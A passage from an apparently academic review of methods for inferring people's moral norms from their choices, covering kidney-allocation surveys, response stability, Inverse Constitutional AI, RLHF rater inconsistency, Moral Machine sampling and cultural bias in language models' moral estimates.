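| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The simple models extracted useful information from the 20 choices, but the language models made almost no use of it. Several did worse with the choices than without them. Newer language models may well do better. Until someone shows that they do, a researcher who has a person's answers to structured questions should fit a simple model to those answers, as the previous section described.

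Language models are more useful when the evidence is messy or the result has to be readable. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) had one language model read a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from that description alone. The ratings were of several kinds, and some were not about morality.

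They measured how much a description helps by the probability the second model gives to the person's real answer. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 0.50 when it knows nothing about the person, 0.75 when it has the description, and 0.85 when it has the past ratings. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is log₂(0.75/0.50) = 0.58 bits from the description and log₂(0.85/0.50) = 0.77 bits from the ratings. The description has kept about three-quarters of the useful information in the ratings. In the study, descriptions kept more than 70%, and they predicted ratings better than the person's demographic details did.

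Losing up to 30% of the information may be acceptable, because a person can read and correct a profile but not a neural network. But the measure only covers prediction. A profile saying that someone "values personal responsibility" might predict their ratings well, yet they may still think that it misdescribes them and that they really care about people keeping their promises.

### From choices to written principles

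Findeis and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn choices into explicit principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and use it to train a chatbot. The inverse method starts from people's choices between pairs of texts, usually two answers from a chatbot, and works back to a list that would explain them. With Maria's kidney choices, it would go like this:

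1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that could explain her choice, such as "prefer the patient with more children" or "prefer the patient whose family relies on them".
2. The program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
3. For each remaining principle, a language model goes back through the pairs and says which patient the principle favours, if it applies at all.
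4. The program counts how often each principle agrees with Maria, drops those that seldom apply or are often wrong, and keeps the best few.
5. A language model that has only the finished list predicts her choices, which shows how much of her judgement the list captures.

Steps 3 and 4 do the most to guard against wrong reasons. A language model can always produce a reason for a choice, and most of the reasons it proposes in step 1 will be wrong. Counting removes the ones that don't fit the other choices, but different lists may fit equally well, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "prefer the patient with more children" and "prefer the patient whose family relies on them" would score the same unless some pair included a childless patient who looked after a parent.

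The list also leaves out how much each principle counts against the others, which is what the weights show best. Maria's list might include "prefer patients with children" and "prefer patients who gain more years". Both are true of her, but they conflict in every difficult case. Her weights show that a child counts for about as much as six years gained. A readable account of Maria would need both the principles and this trade-off.

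### Asking people for their reasons

Choices show people's reasons only indirectly, so another approach is to interview people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three deliberately divisive requests for advice. In one, someone asks a chatbot for advice about abortion.

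The participant first says how the chatbot should respond. The interviewer asks why, and keeps asking until the answers describe what a good adviser would pay attention to. If the participant gives a verdict, such as "Tell her it's wrong", the interviewer looks for the reason behind it, which may be a concern that she should be able to talk to someone wise whom she trusts. The interviewer then writes the value on a card, and the participant checks it. Afterwards participants read short stories about a person who used to act on one card's value and now acts on another's, and say whether that person has become wiser. The cards and these judgments make up the "moral graph", in which an arrow runs from one value to another that participants thought wiser.

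In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. The method has an advantage over the others in this section because each person sees the statement of their value and can reject it. But the trial figures measure satisfaction, and a participant who has just talked with an attentive interviewer may approve a card because it is well written and makes them sound thoughtful.

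### Whose norm is it?

The main hazard in having a language model write norms down is that it may produce a plausible principle that doesn't reflect the person's answers. These models are trained on a great deal of moral argument and can generate a sensible principle for almost any choice. If a model generates the statement that Maria believes in "giving priority to those on whom others depend", the statement may be based on her answers, or the model might generate it for anyone who answered questions about kidney allocation. Maria can't easily tell which, since she may never have put her view into words before and the statement sounds like something a decent person would believe.

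The most direct check is to exchange the statements. Suppose a model writes one for Maria and one for Priya, who gives children three times as much weight. The researcher then uses each statement to predict both women's answers to new cases. The results might look like this:

| Statement given to the model | Maria's new answers | Priya's new answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% correct | 60% correct |
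| Written for Maria | 78% | 63% |
| Written for Priya | 64% | 80% |

Each statement contains something particular to the woman it describes. If each statement had raised both women's figures to 70%, the model would have written down something shared by Maria and Priya, or by most people.

A shared norm can still be Maria's own, so a poor result in this test doesn't prove that the model's statement wasn't based on her answers. Reversing those answers helps to show whether it was. The researcher switches each of her choices to the other patient, gives the altered record to the model and asks for a new statement. If the model is using her answers, it should now describe someone who passes over patients with children. If it still describes someone who favours patients with dependants, the norm came from its training. Findeis and colleagues ran a test of this kind on choices between chatbots'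 answers. When they reversed the choices, the principles their method found changed accordingly, and helped a model to predict preferences contrary to its own.

Both tests concern prediction, not whether Maria accepts the norm. Asking her "is this you?" is too easy a test, because few people would disown a belief in fairness. A better test would have her write down her reasons before she sees any statement, then show her several statements without saying which is hers. Some should come from other people's answers to the same cases, and all should be equally well written. The interviews about abortion could include the same check by offering participants a card from someone else's conversation alongside their own. If people choose the stranger's card as often as their own, their approval is evidence about the quality of the writing rather than about what they believe.

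## Testing whether the model has found a norm

A model can fit Maria's kidney choices well without having found any norm of hers. It may have picked up a habit, a mood or a quirk of the survey. Four questions help to find out, each harder to answer than the one before:

1. Does the model predict answers outside the data it learned from?
2. Does Maria repeat her own answers when the same case comes round again?
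3. Does the model reach its choices in the way she reaches hers?
4. Does she accept the norm when she sees it written down?

Surveys for AI systems nearly always question each person only once, so most research stops at prediction.

### Predicting new answers

Models fitted to one person's choices about which patient should get a kidney correctly predict about 90% of that person's other choices. A model fitted to somebody else would also do well, because people agree about many pairs of patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate model to each participant and ran the models on every possible pair. On average, two participants' models chose the same patient 75% of the time in one study and 73% in another. By this rough measure, a model could predict about three quarters of Maria's choices without having learned anything particular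 about her. Better evidence for Maria's model would be how much more accurately it predicts her choices than other people's models do.

A test is also stricter if it uses answers from a different day. If Maria is tired one afternoon and goes by waiting time alone, a model fitted to half of that afternoon's answers will predict the other half very well, but it may do worse on answers she gives another day.

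Even if a model predicted all of a person's judgments correctly, that wouldn't show that the person holds a norm. If a man on a garden committee favours a newcomer who reminds him of his brother, his choice would be easy to predict even though it doesn't come from a norm.

### Repeating the same case

Someone who judges by a settled norm should at least judge the same case the same way twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that people expect this consistency of moral judgments but not of tastes. A friend would seem inconsistent if they condemned capital punishment on Monday and defended it on Tuesday without learning anything in between, but not if they ordered pasta one day and pizza the next.

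Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. The same people judged the dilemmas again about a week later, with the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings moved at least one point on a seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average crossing covered 3.6 points, and the smallest possible one covers two, so these were mostly not people whose ratings stayed close to the midpoint.

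In those dilemmas, people judge whether someone should act or stand by, whereas in surveys for AI systems they usually choose between two options. Boerstler and colleagues therefore ran two studies with pairs of kidney patients. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make the repeats harder to spot, the researchers swapped which side each patient appeared on and shuffled the list of features. They analysed the responses of participants who had given at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

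Response stability is the share of times that a person gives their own most common answer to a repeated case. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. These are the averages from the second study:

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Hard pair 1 | 63% | 85.8% |
| Hard pair 2 | 53% | 86.4% |
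| Hard pair 3 | 72% | 87.9% |

In hard pair 2, one patient would gain ten years of life, has an elderly dependant and has waited five years. The other would gain twenty years, has no dependants and has waited three years.

People went against their usual answer to the hard pairs 12 to 14% of the time. In the smaller study, the figure was 10% for the one pair that really divided people. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%, which is wider than its results for individual pairs. Stability on the hard pairs varied widely between people, from 100% down to 50%. A 50% score means the person had no usual answer. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

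In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The analysis excluded most recruits, who may well have been more erratic than those it included.

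Carelessness explains little of this inconsistency. In Boerstler's second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also weren't rushing when they changed their answers. On hard pair 2, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the inconsistency either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features.

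The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found was that people waver over close calls. They used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each participant scored the two patients. On the hard pairs, answers were less stable when the scores were closer together (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample, and people who used more features also wavered more. This is a problem for anyone fitting a model, because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another.

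### A ceiling on accuracy

Wavering limits how well any model can do. Suppose that whenever Maria sees a certain hard pair, she picks patient A with probability 0.86 and patient B with probability 0.14. A model that predicts A with probability *q* will be right with probability

0.86*q* + 0.14(1 − *q*) = 0.14 + 0.72*q*

The model's accuracy is highest when *q*, its probability of predicting A, is 1, which makes it right 86% of the time. To do better, it would need information about what makes Maria waver, such as how tired she is. A model that copied her wavering exactly, with *q* at 0.86, would be right only 76% of the time. Maria's own answers on two occasions would match at the same rate.

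The ceiling for a whole survey is the average stability of its cases. If half the pairs are easy ones that Maria answers the same way 99% of the time, and half are like the hard pair, the ceiling is 92.5%. A model with 90% accuracy then has almost nothing left to learn about her usual answers. But if Maria never wavered, a model with the same accuracy would be wrong about a tenth of her settled judgements. Without measuring stability, a researcher cannot tell which situation applies.

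In Boerstler's second study, average stability on the six repeated pairs was 93%, and the models' average accuracy was 89%. The four-point gap doesn't show how far the models were from the ceiling, because they were also tested on dozens of randomly generated pairs, which may have been easier or harder than the six repeated ones.

Measured stability can also make people look steadier than they are. Someone who chose between the same pair by coin toss six times might get four heads and two tails, which would count as 67% stable. On average, people choosing this way would score about 66% after six showings and 59% after twenty. In Keswani's study, people who completed only three sessions saw each repeated pair six times. The distortion is negligible for people who rarely change their answers, but a score of 65% after six showings is no evidence of a preference.

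### Four patterns of change

A changed answer can be a slip or a change of mind. To help separate the two, Keswani and colleagues also fitted a linear model to each session's answers. They checked how often the models from two sessions chose the same patient across 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs when chance alone would give 50%, their score is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures:

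| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They used few features from the start and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with more features, then also moved towards the most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, and their weights changed little |
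| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features, and their weights kept shifting |

People with stable answers relied on fewer features as they went along, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have got tired and fallen back on the feature they cared about most, in which case their early answers are the better guide to their norms. Or they may have worked out what they thought by judging cases, in which case their later answers are better. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Retesting participants after a few weeks might, because those who had only been tired should go back to using more features.

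Instability made people much harder to predict. A neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no method can predict unstable people as accurately as stable ones.

It is harder to say how much the unstable people really changed their weights. Sixty answers determine eight weights only loosely, so the fitted weights vary between sessions even if the person's own weights don't. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a decision-maker who always followed the same rule. In their second study, models fitted to different sessions of the simulated answers agreed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real participants. They took the difference as evidence that real people changed how they decided. But the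 simulated decision-maker never gave an answer by mistake, and such mistakes alone would make the models of a real person's sessions disagree more.

Slips should be as common the next day as the next week, so two of Keswani's results are harder to explain as slips. Models fitted to sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). For people who were unstable on both measures, a model fitted to one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions after that session. Some people seem to have drifted within two weeks, though the average drift was small.

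### Deciding in the same way

Researchers can also ask people how they decide. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans between January and July 2024. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation, said which features should count, and talked through three pairs of patients. In the first pair, two features that the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs came from Boerstler's work, where many people had changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

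Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise gave unequal weight to equal differences in a feature. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two took a patient's children into account only if the children or the patient were young. Another, P18, thought a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter. When a choice was hard, some people based it on a single feature, while others counted how many features favoured each patient.

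A standard linear model can represent counting points but not the rest. If it uses only the difference between two patients, it also treats a choice between patients with one child and none the same as a choice between patients with three and two. A decision tree can represent cut-offs, but it might need an impractical number of rules to cover every situation, and different rules for each person.

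Interviews have weaknesses too. People may give reasons that had no effect on their choices, and many participants confused how they had decided with what they would recommend as a policy. Four of the 20 changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had said working hours shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements. Many said their method was best described as giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, but they could say only which features weighed more, not how much more.

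Cousins and colleagues drew on these interviews to design models they call cognitively faithful, which give each value of a feature its own score. The scores represent how a person edits each feature before comparing the patients, for instance by ignoring it or applying a cut-off. To limit the possibilities, they assume that swapping the two patients makes no difference. They also assume that a person's chances of choosing A over B and B over C determine the chance of choosing A over C. Suppose Maria picks A over B three times out of four, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B over C equally often. In the Bradley-Terry version, her odds of picking A over C must then be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%.

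P18's habit of dismissing small differences can break this assumption. Imagine someone who goes by waiting time, but ignores a gap of two years or less and goes by years of life gained instead:

| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 10 |

This person picks patient A over B and B over C, because in each pair the waits are close and the chosen patient gains more. But C has waited four years longer than A, so the person picks C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Seven of the 20 interviewees seemed to dismiss small differences, but each compared only three pairs, so nobody can tell whether their choices would have formed a cycle like this one.

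Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They ask whether a machine should follow the way people actually decide or an idealised version of it. Someone who noticed such a circle in their own choices might well want to get rid of it, and then a model without the circle would describe their norm better even though it described their choices worse. Predictive accuracy gives little help in deciding between the two kinds of model, since the cognitively faithful models predicted people's choices barely better than a plain linear model did.

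A model may not match a person's own account of what influenced them, even if their answers are steady. Keswani and colleagues asked the people who completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced them, and compared the ratings with the fitted models. The mismatch was largest among the people with the steadiest answers, who relied on few features but reported that several mattered. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features instead. Still, these people may hold a norm that involves more features than the shortcut they used to get through 60 pairs.

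### Accepting the norm

A model could pass every test so far and still describe a norm that Maria would reject. The remaining test is to show her the norm and ask whether she holds it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread instructions on how an AI system should behave, which they had written for an earlier study. They rated on a five-point scale how well the instructions still represented their preferences, then edited them until they did. These people were judging their own words, and some of what people want from an AI system concerns its personality more than morals. But the procedure would work equally well for a norm that a model had inferred.

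The most useful part of the test is letting people edit the norms the model attributes to them. Suppose a model attributes to Maria the norm "prefer patients with children", and she changes it to "prefer patients with young children". The researcher can check which version better predicts her answers to new cases. If her version does, she has corrected the model. If the original predicts better, she may be describing how she would like to judge cases rather than how she actually judges them.

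People can also accept a written norm too easily, so they should see what follows from it. Someone might agree that the kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years, then object when it goes to a single 25-year-old instead of a 40-year-old with three children. The objection would show that the norm as written is incomplete, or that the person hadn't thought it through. The researcher might not learn this from another fifty pairs.

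A refusal also needs interpreting. The man on the garden committee would rightly reject "favour people who resemble my relatives", but someone else might reject an accurate description because it is embarrassing. Asking in private would help to distinguish the two cases. Cousins and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people understand and trust the models fitted to their choices.

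### Noise, or no settled norm?

If Maria picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, she may have a settled norm that she applies unreliably, or she may have no settled norm for such cases and make up an answer each time. A model would be useful if she has a norm, because it could remove her slips, but if she has none, it would attribute to her a view she doesn't hold.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers too readily assume that people have a view to find. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. The paper starts from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews. These people seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway,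 perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people do care about the matter but put together an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a different reminder produces a different answer.

In one set of ratings, the same person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in 14. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. Someone with no firm opinion about a greeting may also still have firm moral norms.

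Their evidence from ratings of harm is more relevant. People rated pairs of requests to a chatbot that meant the same thing but used different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. There were only three such pairs of requests, though, and a reader who didn't follow the technical language may have missed the danger.

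Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent raters were more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. They argue that inconsistency would not push the ratings in one direction if it were only random error. But somebody who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may produce part of this pattern.

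Defenders of the usual methods reply that a better model of noise can handle inconsistent choices. In their view, someone who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where the person is weighing real considerations that come to mind at different times. But they object that someone could also pick A 75% of the time because they are responding to the wording, or to which option comes first. A model should learn the preference but not the reactions to wording or order, and the percentage doesn't distinguish them.

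The kidney studies give some support to both readings. People almost never changed their answers to easy pairs and wavered most over close calls, which is what we would expect if they had settled weights and occasionally slipped. But almost everybody agreed about the easy pairs, so the stable answers there show only that people share some standards, and Maria may still have no settled way of balancing them.

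In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small. It is weaker evidence against settled norms than it appears, because they fitted each model of a whole person to all of that person's sessions, but each session model to only one session. Having far less data would by itself make the session models agree less.

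The evidence best fits a position between the two readings, in which many people have settled views about which features matter but not about how much they matter. The interviewees could usually rank the features but couldn't put numbers on them. Maria may be quite sure that children and years of life both matter without having a fixed rate of exchange between them. If so, reporting a range would be more accurate than saying that she values a child at 6.25 years.

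If people were sure of their general standards and unsure only how to balance them, they should answer questions about general standards more consistently than dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their results with earlier studies of a questionnaire that includes general moral statements. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.66 for the dilemmas, which is within the range of 0.46 to 0.82 for the questionnaire's different topics. General standards may therefore be less settled than they seem. However, these correlations also fall when people move from "agree" to "strongly agree", so they don't show how many people changed sides.

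Several kinds of evidence would help to decide the question for a particular person:

| What the researcher does | Result that favours noise around a settled norm | Result that favours no settled norm |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats easy and hard cases | Answers change almost only in close calls | Answers also change when the person's fitted model gives a clear winner |
| Rewords a case without changing its meaning | The usual answer stays the same | The usual answer depends on the wording |
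| Offers "I have no view" as an answer | The person seldom chooses it | The person often chooses it |
| Asks for reasons each time | The same reasons come up, even when the answer changes | The reasons change along with the answer |
| Shows the person their conflicting answers | They call one a mistake, and give the same verdict a month later | They can't say which was the mistake, or they choose differently a month later |

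Indifference can look like having no norm. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick a different one each time they are asked, even though their view hasn't changed. Giving people the option to toss a coin would reveal this indifference. Repeating a question also can't detect a misunderstanding, because someone who always takes "years on the waiting list" to mean how ill the patient is will answer consistently.

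## Whose norms are captured

A model can pass all of these tests for Maria without revealing anything about people who never took the survey. To count in the results, a person has to come across the study, agree to take part and finish it, and the researchers have to keep the answers. Each step loses some people, and those who remain may hold different norms. Language models have a further problem, because they learn from text that some groups have written far more of than others, and companies then adjust them using ratings from people called labellers.

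### The Moral Machine's volunteers

The Moral Machine's researchers put the website online in June 2016 and relied on it to spread, rather than choosing its 2.3 million users themselves. The site was only in English at first. By March 2017 it was also available in nine other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish but not Hindi, so many people in India could take part only in a second language.

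From October 2016, users could also answer questions about themselves. Awad and colleagues had personal details for about 586,000 users, a quarter of the total, and 27% of these were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The main analysis of personal characteristics covers 492,921 people who answered questions on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion.

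The lopsided sample distorted the results less than one might expect. Awad and colleagues found that none of the six respondent characteristics reversed a preference or changed one by as much as 0.1. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. If two groups give similar answers, having too many of one hardly matters. But the finding covers only what the survey asked about. Someone who thinks it wrong to rank lives at all would probably have closed the page, and data on age or income would not show that they were missing.

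### 130 countries in three clusters

The researchers compared only the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. The smallest sample had 101 people and the largest 448,125. If those 101 people each completed one session, they judged about 200 crashes designed to test age. By a rough calculation, their country's figure for age would have a margin of error of ±0.12, a quarter of the worldwide effect of 0.49.

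For each country, the researchers calculated the nine effects, put them on a common scale and grouped the countries whose nine numbers were most alike. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Members include | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | In between the other two on sparing the young |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
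| Southern | Central and South America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, people of high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

All three clusters had a similar, moderate preference for people who cross legally. The clusters' names are only roughly geographical. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Czechs answered like Latin Americans and Sri Lankans like western Europeans.

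Some of the differences fit what is known about the countries. People in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Countries that differed more from the United States in culture also tended to differ more from it in their crash judgements (a correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, even though the participants were volunteers.

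The patterns suggest that a country's volunteers have something in common with their compatriots, but the figures could still be wrong. Suppose young graduates favour children more than their grandparents do, by the same amount in each country. A sample of young graduates would then give too high a figure for every country, but the countries would stay in the same order and the correlations would be just as strong. Awad and his co-authors warn policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

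### From 1,410 recruits to 404

Studies that pay their participants lose people too. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour for their repeated kidney surveys and still lost most of their recruits:

| Stage | People | Share of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,410 | 100% |
| Passed all attention checks | 1,227 | 87% |
| Also completed at least three sessions | 404 | 29% |
| Also completed at least four | 318 | 23% |
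| Also completed all five | 132 | 9% |

The researchers excluded 183 people who failed attention checks and another 823 who passed but did too few sessions. Excluding the second group was reasonable, because a single session can't show how someone's judgements change. But people with irregular shifts, small children or poor health may find it harder to come back five times, and some of them may have distinctive views about who should get a kidney. The researchers could check for this by comparing the first-session answers of people who stayed with those of people who left.

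Only the 132 people who finished all five sessions answered the most informative questions, which asked them to describe in their own words how they had decided.

### Two raters

In an extreme case, almost nobody supplies the judgements. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right in 200 unavoidable collisions. One version was meant to minimise casualties. Human raters picked the more ethical manoeuvre from each pair, a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into a score, and the program learned to choose manoeuvres that scored highly.

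When trained with the raters' choices, the program chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of test cases, compared with 90.3% without them. Mbrice and his co-authors attribute the gap to raters rewarding self-sacrifice over saving the most lives. They conclude in their abstract that such training teaches a machine ethics "as humans live it".

There were two raters, both from a college population. As the paper acknowledges, its findings about what humans prefer should be read as findings about what these two people preferred. The program may not have captured even their preferences accurately. It sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left saved the most people in half of the scenarios. A moral view that forbids only left turns is implausible, so part of the failure probably came from the training.

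### Whose views language models reflect

Kierans and colleagues list coverage of different cultures as one of the open questions in testing language models' moral predictions. Recent evidence suggests that models make much worse predictions for some populations than for others.

The largest study, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. The survey measured six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Participants rated statements about each from one to five, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-4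 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers.

A model's score for a country combined its errors on the six concerns into one distance. If a model's estimates were 0.3 too low for purity, 0.4 too low for equality and correct for the rest, the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people cared about the six concerns in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

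The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations when questioned in local languages, so having to answer in English does not seem to be the full explanation. The researchers tested this by surveying another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, gave a similar result.

The survey also has weaknesses. Participants answered online, so they may be better educated and better connected than their compatriots, and reweighting by age and sex wouldn't correct that. People in some countries may also choose high numbers more readily whatever the question, so part of the models' error may reflect how people fill in surveys rather than their moral views. The models tested are also old by late-2026 standards. Even so, an error that follows geography this closely is a good reason to ask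 Moroccans rather than rely on a model's estimate for Morocco. In University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail likewise advises social scientists not to replace human participants with language models.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that older models treated most topics as more acceptable than people did, and as less disputed between countries. On sex before marriage, the variance between countries was 0.219 in the survey data but only 0.008 in GPT-2 Large's answers. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

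Language also affects the verdicts of a single model. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave nine models dilemmas from English and Chinese sources, and varied the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning separately. Changing the language of the question shifted verdicts by 3.5 percentage points, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted them by 7.2. Someone who asks in Chinese could therefore get a verdict closer to the one the model would give in English if the model reasons in English, and the answer would not show this. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models matched people's judgements best in English, even when researchers had collected the judgements separately from speakers of each language.

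Models don't represent all English speakers equally either. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reviews evidence that models' opinions on American policy are closest to those of younger, college-educated liberals, and argues that models tend to leave religion out. It also cites a comparison of 19 models whose ideology varied with the region they came from.

The Moral Machine's users were also mostly young and college-educated. In Takemoto's study, larger language models agree with the Moral Machine's averages. One reason for such agreement may be that the models and the averages over-represent the same sort of person.

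Small differences between a model's answers and people's deserve some suspicion. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Researchers should vary such details before concluding that a model favours one group's morals.

### Three complaints

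The objection that a study has captured the wrong people's norms can mean three different things.

A complaint about whose norms a study captures may be that its sample doesn't match the population. The Moral Machine's sample had too many men, and Keswani's study kept only the participants who came back. This complaint is factual, and better recruitment can answer it.

A study may sample the wrong population. Keswani and colleagues recruited members of the public through a survey company. Even a perfect sample of the public would not show what transplant doctors or people waiting for a kidney think. Better sampling can't decide which group's norms should count. Doctors know more about what years of dialysis do to a patient. Patients have the most at stake, though each has a reason to favour rules that would help them. The public supplies the donated organs.

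Awad and colleagues defend their sample partly by redefining the population. They suggest that it represents people who are keen on technology, who are the most likely to have opinions about driverless cars and to buy one. That may make the sample a good match for likely buyers, but the cars will also drive past people who never wanted one, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas are partly about whether to hit pedestrians.

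Finally, the objection may mean that some of those affected can't answer. The Moral Machine's 20 characters include a baby, a dog and a cat, but animals and very young children can't use the website. The people who did answer treated such characters very differently. Replacing a lone adult with a girl raised the chance of being spared by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by 0.16.

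Babies and cats hold no moral norms, so a description of the norms people hold is complete without them. Leaving them out matters once someone uses the description to guide a machine that could hurt them. Homeless people, who also appear among the characters, do hold moral norms. Few of them are likely to have used the website, but researchers could find them and ask.

### What the remedies fix

Reweighting gives more influence to answers from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Each answer's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. If women are 50% of the population but 30% of the sample, each woman's answer counts 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 times and each man's counts 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 times.

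Awad and colleagues reweighted their sample of users in the United States to match census data. They divided people into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and compared the groups' sizes with 15 million census survey records. Twenty groups, covering less than 4% of the census data, had no users, so the researchers dropped them. Reweighting made little difference to any result except the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

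This partly answers the complaint that the sample doesn't match the population, but it assumes that women who visited the site judge similarly to women who didn't. It also works only for characteristics that the census survey records. The survey doesn't record religion, although more religious users were more inclined to spare humans over pets and less inclined to spare people who crossed legally.

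Reweighting also leaves researchers to decide which population the results should represent. To produce a worldwide figure, they could weight every country equally, which gives Luxembourg as much influence as China, or weight countries by population, which gives China and India the most. Awad and his co-authors consider both options justifiable but open to criticism.

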